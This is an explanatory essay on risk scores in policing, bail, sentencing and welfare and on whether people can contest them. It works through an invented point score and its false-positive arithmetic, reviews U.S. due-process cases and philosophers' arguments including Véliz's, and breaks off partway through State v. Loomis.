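# Decisions based on predictions about people: predictive policing, risk scores and the due-process objection

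## How risk scores work and what it takes to contest a decision

Police forces, courts and welfare agencies in many countries use statistical predictions about people to decide whom to stop, detain, imprison or investigate. Officials usually receive the prediction as a risk score, a number or grade for how likely an event is among people who share a person's recorded features. Vendors promote these tools as accurate, fair and efficient. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that flaws common to all such tools cancel those benefits. Other critics, including the philosopher Carissa Véliz, object that people cannot contest a prediction the way they could contest an accusation. They argue that a state that decides this way gives up due process, the fair procedure it owes people before it takes away their liberty, money or benefits.

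### Findings and predictions

When police arrest a man for burglary, they claim that he broke into a particular house on a particular night. He can answer with an alibi, or show that the fingerprint on the window is someone else's. If police instead visit him because a program ranks him among the residents most likely to commit burglary, they are relying on the claim that people with records like his often do so. An alibi doesn't help him, because that claim is about a group and not about what he did on a particular night.

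A similar shift happens in court between verdict and sentence. To convict a woman of robbery as the getaway driver, prosecutors must prove that she drove the car. At sentencing, the judge may also read a risk score, such as one from the commercial program COMPAS, and her term may depend partly on how often people with similar histories commit new crimes.

Welfare agencies also act both on specific accusations and on resemblance to past cases. If an agency stops a benefit because it believes the claimant hid her wages in March, she can refute the claim with her payslips. If it singles her out because her file resembles those of past fraudsters, its claim is only that the files are similar. An investigator can still find out whether she cheated, but if the agency freezes her payments in the meantime, she is harmed before anyone has found anything.

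*Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* (Beyleveld and Brownsword, 2019) starts from two concerns that legal scholars had raised about the move from punishing to preventing. Bernard Harcourt warned in 2007 that prediction tools were shaping ideas of just punishment, when an independent theory of punishment ought to decide whether to use the tools. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner argued in 2014 that the duty to prevent harm is in tension with the presumption of innocence, because prevention may require the state to act before it has reasonable suspicion, or even against innocent people. Beyleveld and Brownsword treat the principles of just punishment as the benchmark for prevention too. They reject the argument, made by defenders of prevention, that it does not need the safeguards of the criminal trial because it manages risk and condemns nobody.

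### Building a score

Suppose a city wants to know which residents will commit a serious offence in the next year. Its analysts collect the files of past residents whose outcomes they already know (the reference group) and look for features that went together with offending. They settle on three and give each a weight:

- one point for each recorded arrest, up to four points;
- two points if the person is under 25;
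- one point if the person has no fixed address.

Anyone with five points or more counts as "high risk". Five is the threshold, the score at which officials start to treat a person differently.

For example, a 23-year-old man with a fixed address and three recorded arrests would get three points for the arrests, two for his age and none for housing. His total of five would make him "high risk". But if a clerical error had put another man's arrest on his record because they share a name, his correct score would be four, below the high-risk threshold.

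Simple rules like these have consequences that are easy to miss. Being under 25 adds as many points as two arrests, so on his twenty-fifth birthday the man's score drops from five to three with the same uncorrected record. Because points for arrests are capped, nobody aged 25 or over with a fixed address can score more than four, however many arrests they have. The analysts may have had good statistical grounds for these rules, but a person who sees only the words "high risk" has no way to find out whether they did.

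Real scores can be almost as simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which American judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, predicts three outcomes from nine factors: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Researchers built it from a reference group of 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Advancing Pretrial, which publishes the tool's documentation, explains that staff look up the factors in local databases and software computes the points, which become two scores from 1 to 6 and a "flag" for violence. The judge makes the final decision. Two of the three outcomes are arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime because police arrest some innocent people and never catch many offenders. The invented score has the same weakness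 in its inputs, because it adds a point for every recorded arrest, whether or not a conviction followed.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates three decisions that are easy to confuse, which helps show where such a system can go wrong. In the notation used here, Y = 1 if the person really would do the predicted thing, x stands for the person's true features, and τ is the threshold, expressed as a probability.

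- An official who knew everything would simply flag the people for whom Y = 1.
- An official who knew only the features, but knew exactly how they relate to offending, would flag a person if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ, that is, if the true share of offenders among people with those features exceeds the threshold.
- Real officials flag a person if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of that share and x̃ is whatever the file contains.

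For the man of 23, x̃ includes three arrests and x includes two. The model may be flawless and the decision still wrong.

### How many flagged people would have offended?

Suppose the city scores 100,000 residents, of whom 1,000 would commit a serious offence in the coming year, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that the tool is fairly good, flagging 80% of the people who would offend and only 10% of those who would not.

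| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,700 people the tool flags, 800 would offend, or about 7.5%. The other 9,900 are false positives. They outnumber the true positives by about twelve to one because they come from a much larger group. The tool flags a tenth of the 99,000 people who would not offend and four fifths of the 1,000 who would.

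A flagged resident is seven and a half times as likely to offend as a resident picked at random, but more than nine in ten flagged residents will not offend. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 89.9% of residents correctly, although a tool that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate and the threshold. If the base rate were 20%, as it might be in a group with long criminal records, the same tool would flag 16,000 future offenders and 8,000 others, so two thirds of the flags would be right. With the original 1% base rate, the city could instead raise the threshold. If the tool then caught half of the future offenders and flagged only 2% of the rest, it would flag 2,480 people, about 20% of them correctly, and miss 500 offenders instead of 200. Statistics can't settle which threshold is better. Someone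 has to decide how many innocent people the city may bother or lock up for each offender it catches, which Freiesleben and colleagues call an ethical choice.

### Due process

The modern American list of what a fair procedure must contain owes much to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case about welfare. New York City was ending people's welfare payments after a written review and offering a proper hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a wrong decision could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It required timely notice with detailed reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to speak in person and cross-examine adverse witnesses, a lawyer if the person could retain one, and an impartial decision-maker who relies only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing and gives reasons. A remedy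 also belongs on the list, because a hearing that cannot change anything is of little use. New York already had one, since a recipient who won at the later hearing got back the money that officials had wrongly withheld.

Justice Black dissented, writing that the ruling left the government helpless to stop paying people it did not owe until it had held a hearing for each of them. This objection still comes up in arguments about fraud detection.

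Six years later the Court drew back. Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety and back trouble, had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent a questionnaire, obtained reports from Eldridge's doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that the disability seemed to have ended. Eldridge disputed this in a letter, lost, and went to court to demand a hearing before the money stopped. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) six justices, with two dissenting, said that no such hearing was necessary. They set out three factors that courts must weigh:

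- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that additional safeguards would cost.

Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need, so the majority gave the private interest less weight than in *Goldberg*. It thought the risk of error was modest because the decision turned mostly on medical reports. Eldridge's representative could see the whole file, and the agency had to state its reasons. Eldridge could reply with new evidence and still have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The wait for that hearing was more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession,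 and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

To apply the test to the invented score, suppose that judges use it to keep "high risk" defendants in jail until trial. The private interest is liberty, which is among the weightiest. The risk of error depends on what counts as an error. If it means a wrong score for the man of 23, the cause is bad records, and the state could give him a copy of the three arrests at almost no cost so that he could point to the one that is not his. If it means a wrong prediction that he would offend, the arithmetic above shows that more than nine in ten positives are false, and a hearing helps only those who can bring facts that the score leaves out. The government can point to the offences it hopes to prevent and to the expense of hearings for 10,700 people. On balance, the case for showing people their data is very strong, and because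 they face jail, there is a strong case for a hearing too.

The majority in *Mathews* also said that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedure. This usually helps the government, which can argue that its system mostly works. But when a tool predicts a rare event, the same rule helps the people it flags, because most of them are false positives.

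If a high score led only to a phone call from a social worker, a court might never reach the balancing test. Constitutional due process in the United States protects people when the government deprives them of "liberty" or "property", and being put on a list does not obviously deprive them of either.

Other legal systems provide similar protections under other names. English judges speak of natural justice or procedural fairness, which includes the right to a hearing and to an unbiased decision-maker. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to hear people before acting against them, to let them see their files and to give reasons. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people certain rights to contest decisions based solely on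 automated processing.

### What it takes to contest a score

To contest a decision is to challenge it before someone who can change it, with enough information to show what is wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish this from recourse, which takes the decision as correct and advises the person on how to get a better result next time. For the man of 23, recourse would mean waiting until he is 25, whereas contesting would mean saying that the arrest is not his. In their account, contestability requires only enough evidence to make the authority look again, not enough to overturn the decision. Even so, the person has to find the error, and the institution may prefer that it stay hidden.

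An explanation alone is seldom enough to contest a decision successfully. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons but no evidence, has evidence but nowhere to take it, has a forum that follows no clear standards, or wins but sees nothing corrected. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases lawyers choose to bring, and 11 is a small sample. It is still suggestive that challengers lost all four cases in which the organisation gave a detailed explanation of its decision but no access to the evidence.

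A person with a high score can contest five things: the data, the model, whether the model fits their case, the threshold, and the use of a prediction to make the decision at all. Each challenge needs different evidence, and often a different forum.

The simplest complaint, and the one made in the invented case, is that the data are wrong. To make it, a person must see the entries behind the total. Huang and Grote point out that the popular explanations that describe what would have changed the result ("with one point fewer you would not have been high risk") are a poor way to find a bad record, and that it is easier to ask people whether their file is right. The rules for the Public Safety Assessment go some way towards making such a check possible. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires local staff to print the result for each of the nine factors, along with the three scores,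 on every report.

Challenging the model means arguing that the weights are wrong, or that the model uses a feature it should not. Perhaps age deserves one point and not two, in which case the man of 23 scores four even with the wrong arrest on file. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a way to make this kind of challenge precise. Developers can usually build many models from the same data that perform about equally well but disagree about particular people. If six of ten such models flag the man and four do not, at least four are wrong about him, whichever answer is right. He can then say that a model picked at random from that set had at least a 40% chance of misjudging him. The argument is good, but he cannot make it alone, because only the developer or a well-equipped expert can build the other nine models. A challenge to a forbidden feature, such as race, is easier to state but still requires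 someone to rerun the model with that feature changed.

A model can also be sound in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model marks as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he belongs to the other 5%, and he needs some medical knowledge to do it. The man of 23 might show that all three arrests came from a single protest. The score doesn't take that into account, so an official must judge how much it lowers the risk, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions make the best possible use of it, which a tired official reading a letter may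 not do.

Someone who contests the threshold accepts the data and the model but argues that five is too low. The evidence is the kind of table given above, with its 9,900 false positives, and no single person's file contains that. An appeals officer can correct an arrest record but usually has no authority to change the threshold for everyone, so this complaint should go to whoever sets the policy, or to a court that can review it.

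The broadest challenge is to the use of prediction itself. Some critics hold that a prediction cannot be false when someone makes it, which would leave the person it concerns with nothing to refute. More practically, Wang and colleagues propose treating any system that bases decisions on such predictions as illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids a list of recurring flaws. One of these flaws is that predicting an outcome does not show how an intervention will affect it. The city might identify the right 800 people and still not know whether a police visit makes them more or less likely to offend. Under this rule, the developer would have to answer that question before the system scored the 23-year-old man.

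## The argument that predictions about individuals cannot be contested

In *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz compares today's predictive software with the oracles and court astrologers of earlier societies. She argues that people who predict how others will behave are often trying to influence them. She summarizes the argument in an essay for The Economist, *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (Véliz, 2026).

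The due-process argument is that facts belong to the past and the present, so a statement about what someone will do is never a fact. On this view, an official who acts on such a statement is passing a verdict on that person, who cannot dispute it because it rests on patterns in data and has no stated criteria. Acting on the prediction can also make it come true, in which case nobody notices the mistake. Governments and companies that want to predict people also have a reason to watch them, and watching and predicting together give them control.

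In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast about the book, Véliz accepts predictions about populations, which public health services need, but opposes predictions about individuals, above all in the justice system. The two are hard to separate, because a risk score for one person is a prediction about a population applied to one of its members. By Véliz's rule, the invented city may use its 7.5% figure, the share of flagged residents who would offend, to decide how many youth workers to hire, but an officer may not use it to choose which homes to visit. Her objection therefore concerns what officials do with a prediction more than the prediction itself.

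### Can a prediction be false?

An accusation is true or false when someone makes it, but Véliz holds that a prediction is neither, because "there are no facts about what doesn't exist". Martin Cohen quotes this line from her book in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a critical review in The Philosopher. In a Lawfare podcast, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she argues that the accused can contest a decision based on evidence and clear criteria, but have nothing to argue against when a court sets bail or a sentence on a prediction, since nobody can verify or falsify it.

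Two law scholars reached a similar conclusion from privacy law. Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, argue that predictions about the future raise problems that inferences about the past or present do not, and that the law wrongly lumps them together. They name four:

- **Fossilization.** Predictions come from past data, so they carry old patterns, including unjust ones, into new decisions.
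- **Unfalsifiability.** Until the predicted event happens or fails to happen, the person cannot challenge the prediction as false.
- **Preemptive intervention.** If someone steps in to prevent the event, nobody can find out whether it would have happened.
- **Self-fulfilling prophecy.** Decisions based on a prediction can bring about the thing predicted.

Unfalsifiability matters most for due process, because many laws protect people by letting them correct false data about themselves. In a 2026 essay for TeachPrivacy, his training company, Solove describes falsity as the main legal ground on which individuals can contest algorithms. The 23-year-old man in the invented city could use a right of correction to remove another man's arrest from his file, but not to challenge the claim that men like him are dangerous.

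Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, noted that other writers had made most of these points before. She also pointed out that information need not be true to count as personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR can therefore cover a prediction about someone even if the prediction can't be called a fact.

Cohen disputes Véliz's premise. It seems true already that two and two will make four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east, so at least some statements about the future look factual. These examples don't much help someone in front of a judge, because neither arithmetic nor the Earth's rotation depends on what anybody decides to do. But the dispute may not matter much for due process. Even if it is already a fact that the man of 23 will commit no offence next year, he can't prove it at a hearing, and the city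 can't prove the opposite, because the evidence does not exist yet.

A better reply is that people can check a probability against what happens to a group. Véliz grants this for weather forecasts. In *The Fight for the Future*, an interview with The Creative Process, she says she has a reason to trust her app if it rains on 60% of the occasions when it gives a 60% chance. Statisticians call such forecasts calibrated. In the notation used earlier, a model is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | p̂ = s) = s for every score s. For example, 20% of the people it scores at 20% go on to do the predicted thing.

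Suppose a court's tool gives each of 100 released defendants a 20% chance of a new arrest. If police later arrest 19 or 22 of them, the tool's estimate was good. If police arrest only eight, the tool almost certainly overstated the risk, because if the true risk were 20%, fewer than one such group in a thousand would have eight or fewer arrests.

An auditor who has the outcomes can show that a set of scores is wrong, but a single defendant cannot. Whether or not he is arrested again, the result is consistent with a 20% risk. He also needs his answer at the bail hearing, before anyone can count outcomes. Only the agency can run the test, so it makes sense to require it to do so and to give defence lawyers the results.

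Calibration alone is not enough, because a tool that gave every defendant the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a judge tell them apart. Two calibrated tools can also give the same man different scores if one groups him by age and arrest record and the other also considers his job. The rate might be 20% among young men with three arrests but 8% among those of them in steady work. Both figures would be correct for their groups, and he can reasonably argue about which one is his risk without knowing the future.

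Véliz also worries that companies treat probabilities as certainties. A firm with data suggesting a 70% chance that Jack smokes might raise his insurance premium as if he did. But whether Jack smokes is a fact about the present, so he could easily refute the firm if it told him what it believed. His problem comes from secrecy and a careless threshold, and requiring notice would go a long way to solving it. The 23-year-old man has a harder problem, because notice alone would not let him show what he will do next year.

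### Verdicts without criteria

Véliz draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people use some sentences to do things, as an official does in pronouncing a couple married. She counts predictions among these sentences and calls them veiled commands. Her example in Warburton's interview *The best books on Prophecy* (2026) is that anyone who says there will be no jobs for computer scientists is telling students not to study computer science. She told Green in the Oxford podcast that a prediction about a particular person creates "a verdict, a sentence".

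Véliz herself notes that a forecast of rain is also advice to take an umbrella. The person who gets that advice is the one who would get wet, whereas with a risk score, the judge gets the advice and the defendant suffers if it is bad. How close the score comes to a verdict depends on the rule for acting on it. If the law tells judges to detain everyone above a threshold, the score determines the outcome. If a judge considers it alongside other evidence, hears objections and is free to ignore it, the score is closer to an expert witness's opinion.

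In The Economist, Véliz complains that people cannot contest these decisions because they rest on "black-boxed pattern-matching" and lack clear criteria. Some tools do hide their criteria, but the Public Safety Assessment has nine published factors, and the invented city could publish its point system too. The man of 23 would then know why he scored five. He still couldn't dispute that he is 23, and he would have no way to argue that his age should not count against him. A driver who broke the speed limit can't argue that speeding was safe in her case either, but she could have avoided the penalty by slowing down.

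Legal scholars had noticed much of this problem earlier and mostly asked for better procedure. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Keats Citron examined the automated systems American agencies used to make decisions, including those about welfare benefits. In Colorado, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, so claimants were subject to rules that no legislature or agency had adopted. Citron proposed that agencies test their software, keep an audit trail for each decision, and make hearing officers explain how far they had relied on the computer. The Colorado system applied rules and made no predictions, which suggests that hidden criteria are a problem with automation in general.

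In *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed that organisations tell people what they are trying to predict and what sorts of data they use, and let people challenge the process before a neutral arbiter. The hearing would examine how the organisation arrived at its prediction, so a person could take part without proving anything about the future.

Others argue that machine decisions can satisfy due process with little change to the law. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that American constitutional and administrative law would usually permit agencies to use machine learning. They rely partly on the risk of error, one of the *Mathews* factors. An agency can measure how often an algorithm errs on cases whose outcomes it already knows, and it seldom does this for its own staff. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020),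 Aziz Huq found the reasons for such a right weak, partly because human judgement can be opaque and biased too. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

These replies work best if the purpose of a hearing is accuracy. Even then, calibration is weak protection when the predicted event is rare. The invented city's tool could correctly estimate each flagged person's risk at 7.5%, and the city would still have to defend acting on such a low risk.

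The article *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and Kapoor with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, adds a practical objection. One of the seven flaws it lists is that making a tool contestable undercuts the reasons for having it. Agencies adopt these tools because they expect them to be cheaper, more consistent and more accurate than officials. If an agency explains every score, hears every objection and lets officials depart from the result, it must pay for the staff and accept less consistency. Choosing a simpler model that people can follow may also reduce accuracy. An agency can still decide that fairness justifies these losses, but it should not count the full savings if it also promises a real hearing.

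Other flaws on the list weaken the claim of accuracy. Agencies often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they use a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes. The people a tool scores may differ from those whose records developers used to build it. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written, in a passage Solove quotes for TeachPrivacy, that predicting social behaviour accurately "is not a solvable technology problem". Models have improved quickly, so how much more they could learn from a court file is an open question. But the file cannot record future events that will change a person's life, such as a job offer or a new friendship.

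### Predictions made by people

Judges were predicting who was dangerous long before they had risk-assessment software. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows American federal judges to jail defendants before trial if no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family and supported their prediction with wiretaps and testimony from two witnesses.

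The majority held that detention under the Act was regulation, not punishment, and relied heavily on the Act's procedures. Defendants may have a lawyer, testify, present evidence and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The government must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, the judge must give written reasons, and a higher court can review the decision immediately. Justice Marshall, dissenting, associated laws of this kind with tyranny and the police state.

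Salerno could not prove that he would harm nobody if the court released him, but he could attack the recordings and the witnesses, because the prediction rested on claims about what he had already done. This is a serious but partial answer to the view that predictions cannot be contested, since a defendant might discredit one witness and still look dangerous on the rest of the evidence.

Véliz would probably count *Salerno* as another example of the problem. In the interview with McBrien and colleagues, she says that many important decisions about justice rest on questionable predictions even without AI. One of her examples is police who act on a guess about how a jury would see a case instead of letting a jury decide.

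A prediction made by people can also be as hard to contest as one made by a secret algorithm. The U.S. government's No Fly List bars people from flights because officials suspect they pose a terrorist threat. The standard is reasonable suspicion, which requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen American citizens and permanent residents sued after airlines refused to let them board. They had complained through the government's redress programme, which would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list and gave them no reasons.

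In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown, of the federal court in Oregon, weighed the *Mathews* factors and ruled that this procedure violated due process. She ordered the government to create a new one that would tell people whether they were on the list, give them reasons they could respond to, and consider their evidence, while still protecting national security. That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. It revised the procedure, and in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the new version, which still lets officials withhold secret evidence.

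A mistake like the one that put the 23-year-old man over the threshold also occurred in a case that involved no algorithm. In 2004 an FBI agent placed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the next January. The error came to light only because she sued. Nine years after the arrest, a judge ordered the government to correct its records. Checking the form would have revealed the mistake on the first day.

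Notice and reasons gave the *Latif* plaintiffs much of what they had lacked, and the judge could order both without abolishing the no-fly list. The deeper problem for those who remained on it is that nobody can measure how often officials are right about them, because they cannot board the planes they supposedly threaten.

### Errors that leave no trace

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about what it predicts because people act on it. Véliz's main example is hiring. Suppose a company's software rates an applicant as unemployable, and most other companies use similar software trained on similar data. The applicant finds no work, which the companies can cite as proof that the software was right, and nobody will ever know how good an employee the applicant would have been. In The Economist, Véliz compares such predictions to "perfect crimes" because they produce no sign of error.

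The same thing can happen in a court. Suppose a judge detains 200 defendants for a month because a tool flagged them. If the judge had released them at once, 60 of them (30%) would have committed an offence within a year. But some lose their jobs or homes because of the month in jail, and 80 of the 200 (40%) offend. An evaluator who sees this rate will think that the tool was right to flag them, and perhaps that it underestimated the risk, even though 20 of the 80 offended because they were detained.

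If the judge had instead locked up all 200 for the whole year, there would have been no offences on the street to count, and the record would look the same whether the true figure was 60 or six. This is Matsumi and Solove's preemptive intervention problem. It removes the evidence altogether, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction, as in the case of the month in jail, adds misleading evidence.

To test the prediction, an evaluator needs to know what a person would do if officials left him alone. Once officials act on him, the evaluator can observe only what he does afterward. Police data can go wrong in a related way, through feedback loops in which patrols produce the arrests that guide later patrols.

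A court could recover some of the missing information by releasing a random sample of the people it would otherwise detain, or by comparing similar defendants who happened to come before strict and lenient judges. With random release, the court knowingly takes a risk with the public. The comparison works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. Few agencies will use either method unless they are required to.

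Not every prediction about people fulfils itself, either. If the invented city sent flagged residents a job offer instead of a police officer, acting on the prediction might make it false, which would be a success. In her summary of the book, *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz writes that Muhammad Ali's forecast of an easy victory over Joe Frazier in 1971 made Frazier fight harder and win.

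In the same piece Véliz makes a stronger claim, that when predictions about people get more accurate, it is because someone is determining what they will do. This is plainly true of a prison, where a jailer can say with confidence where an inmate will be tomorrow, but it goes too far as a general rule. Researchers can test a new tool on old files from cases in which no official saw its scores. If the tool sorts those people correctly, its scores cannot have caused what they did. The old files still reflect the choices of the police and judges of the time, so the test rules out only the influence of the tool itself.

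Sometimes the predicted event never takes place. When the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to estimate their grades. No student could prove what grade they would have received. Students protested together, and the government backed down. Véliz says in the interview with McBrien and colleagues that such protests are rare because most people never learn that an algorithm was involved, or are too isolated to organise. The students won by challenging the use of prediction itself, which individual appeals rarely allow.

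Matsumi and Solove would like legislatures to deal with part of the problem in advance. According to Hildebrandt's review for Jotwell, their draft suggests expiry dates for predictions and a way for people to escape the consequences of unverifiable ones. An expiry date would at least prevent an old score from being used against a person for life, though it would not help someone already in jail when the score expires.

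### Surveillance and control

The political part of Véliz's argument starts with the need for data. An organisation that wants to predict people's lives has a reason to collect information about them. In a passage from the book reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, she writes that if nobody were trying to make such predictions, there would be less interest in surveilling people and so in controlling them. She calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime".

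She supports this with the history of the Roman republic. As it weakened, she says, astrologers began to predict an emperor, and people who believed them gave up on the republic. This is weak evidence, since people may have gone to astrologers because the republic was already failing. She partly concedes this when she describes a vicious circle between uncertainty and prophecy. She also cites Hannah Arendt, who observed that the Nazis presented their actions as fulfilling a prophecy, and a later section discusses the use of prediction to detain people in Xinjiang.

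Some predictive tools don't require mass surveillance. Staff can complete the Public Safety Assessment, for example, from court and police records that would exist without it. Governments also watch people to solve crimes that have already happened, so they don't need predictions as a reason. But prediction gives them a reason to watch more people for longer. Police investigating a burglary have a reason to look at a few suspects until the investigation ends. If they are trying to predict burglaries, they have a reason to keep a file on everyone indefinitely, because anyone might commit one and the risk never ends.

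Prediction can also help officials avoid responsibility. McBrien and colleagues report Véliz's account of how bureaucrats, who could claim neither divine right nor election, came to justify their decisions with statistics. She argues that technology companies now do the same, and that opaque methods let people blame the algorithm. Due process requires a decision-maker whom the person can address. If the judge defers to the score and the vendor replies that the judge decided, neither takes responsibility for answering the defendant's complaint.

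### What the state owes each person

Even an accurate, open and well-tested tool would treat people according to what others have done. Barbara Underwood discussed this in *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979), an early legal study of statistical prediction. She wrote that factors beyond a person's control "present the greatest threat to individual autonomy" when officials use them to predict behaviour. Factors that people can control pose a different danger, because officials who rely on them put people at a disadvantage for conduct that is not itself wrong, and so steer their lawful choices.

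In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen asks whether officials who use predictive tools well still violate the right to be "treated as an individual". The paper sets aside biased data and bad models because they are problems with using the tools badly. Ronald Dworkin thought that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction was unjust, however accurate the prediction, because it denies the person equal respect. Antony Duff argued that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen finds Duff's argument attractive but incomplete. The presumption ends once a court has convicted someone, so it can't explain what would be wrong with using group statistics to set the sentence.

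*United States v. Shonubi* (1997) shows why that gap matters. A court had convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips, but officials had found the drug on him only once. The trial court estimated the total by multiplying the amount found by eight, and an appeals court sent the case back. Prosecutors then offered statistics on the amounts seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeals court rejected the sentence again because the figures concerned drug trafficking in general, not Shonubi. The disputed amounts were facts about the past, so part of what people dislike about risk scores, that they judge one person by the records of others, would remain even if Véliz were wrong about the future.

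Jorgensen concludes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and cannot do so just by pointing to a lower average crime rate. It may use a factor to predict crime only under three conditions:

- people can deliberately control whether the factor applies to them;
- the state is open about using it, clearly enough for citizens to criticise the practice;
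- any burdens that people cannot avoid are outweighed by benefits to those same people.

The invented score does badly. The man of 23 cannot choose his age, may have little choice about having a fixed address, and had no control over the arrest that belonged to someone else. Jorgensen also argues that before the state harms a person, it needs confidence that is not easily upset by new information. The score does not provide this, since correcting one entry moves the man from "high risk" to below the threshold.

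Officials often object to the second condition, arguing that offenders who know the factors will game them. Jorgensen replies that gaming is harmful only if people can easily change a factor without changing what it indicates. Studying for the American law school admission test, for example, also prepares students for law school. Similarly, if police treat large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which bomb-makers use, as a warning sign, publicising this may discourage some preparations for an attack. It also lets farmers explain their purchases, which reduces false positives.

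On this view, prediction is permissible in principle, but the usual tools for bail and street crime don't meet the conditions because they rely on unchosen features or on the effects of poverty. Jorgensen thinks predictive tools might be justifiable against white-collar crime. A trader can learn which transactions attract scrutiny and avoid them, or keep the paperwork that explains them.

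## Sentencing in Wisconsin: State v. Loomis and the COMPAS score

Wisconsin's corrections department adopted the commercial risk tool COMPAS statewide in 2012, and the files judges read before sentencing included its scores. In the case of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether due process allowed this. Its decision, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), remains the best-known American ruling on contesting a risk score.

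Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets a judge count dismissed charges against a defendant at sentencing.

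The corrections department then prepared a background report for the judge and attached a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe, a private company, had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide on placement, supervision and treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. In the report, the department warned against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores to choose the sentence.

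Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

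Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued that due process forbade a judge even to consider the COMPAS assessment. For the State, Schimel and Remington (2016) first argued that Horne had properly exercised ordinary judicial discretion. Horne had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent.

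### Checking the answers without the formula

Loomis argued that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that nobody could check a score whose formula Northpointe kept as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence lawyers had not fully seen. A Wisconsin appeals court had since applied the same reasoning to ordinary sentences.

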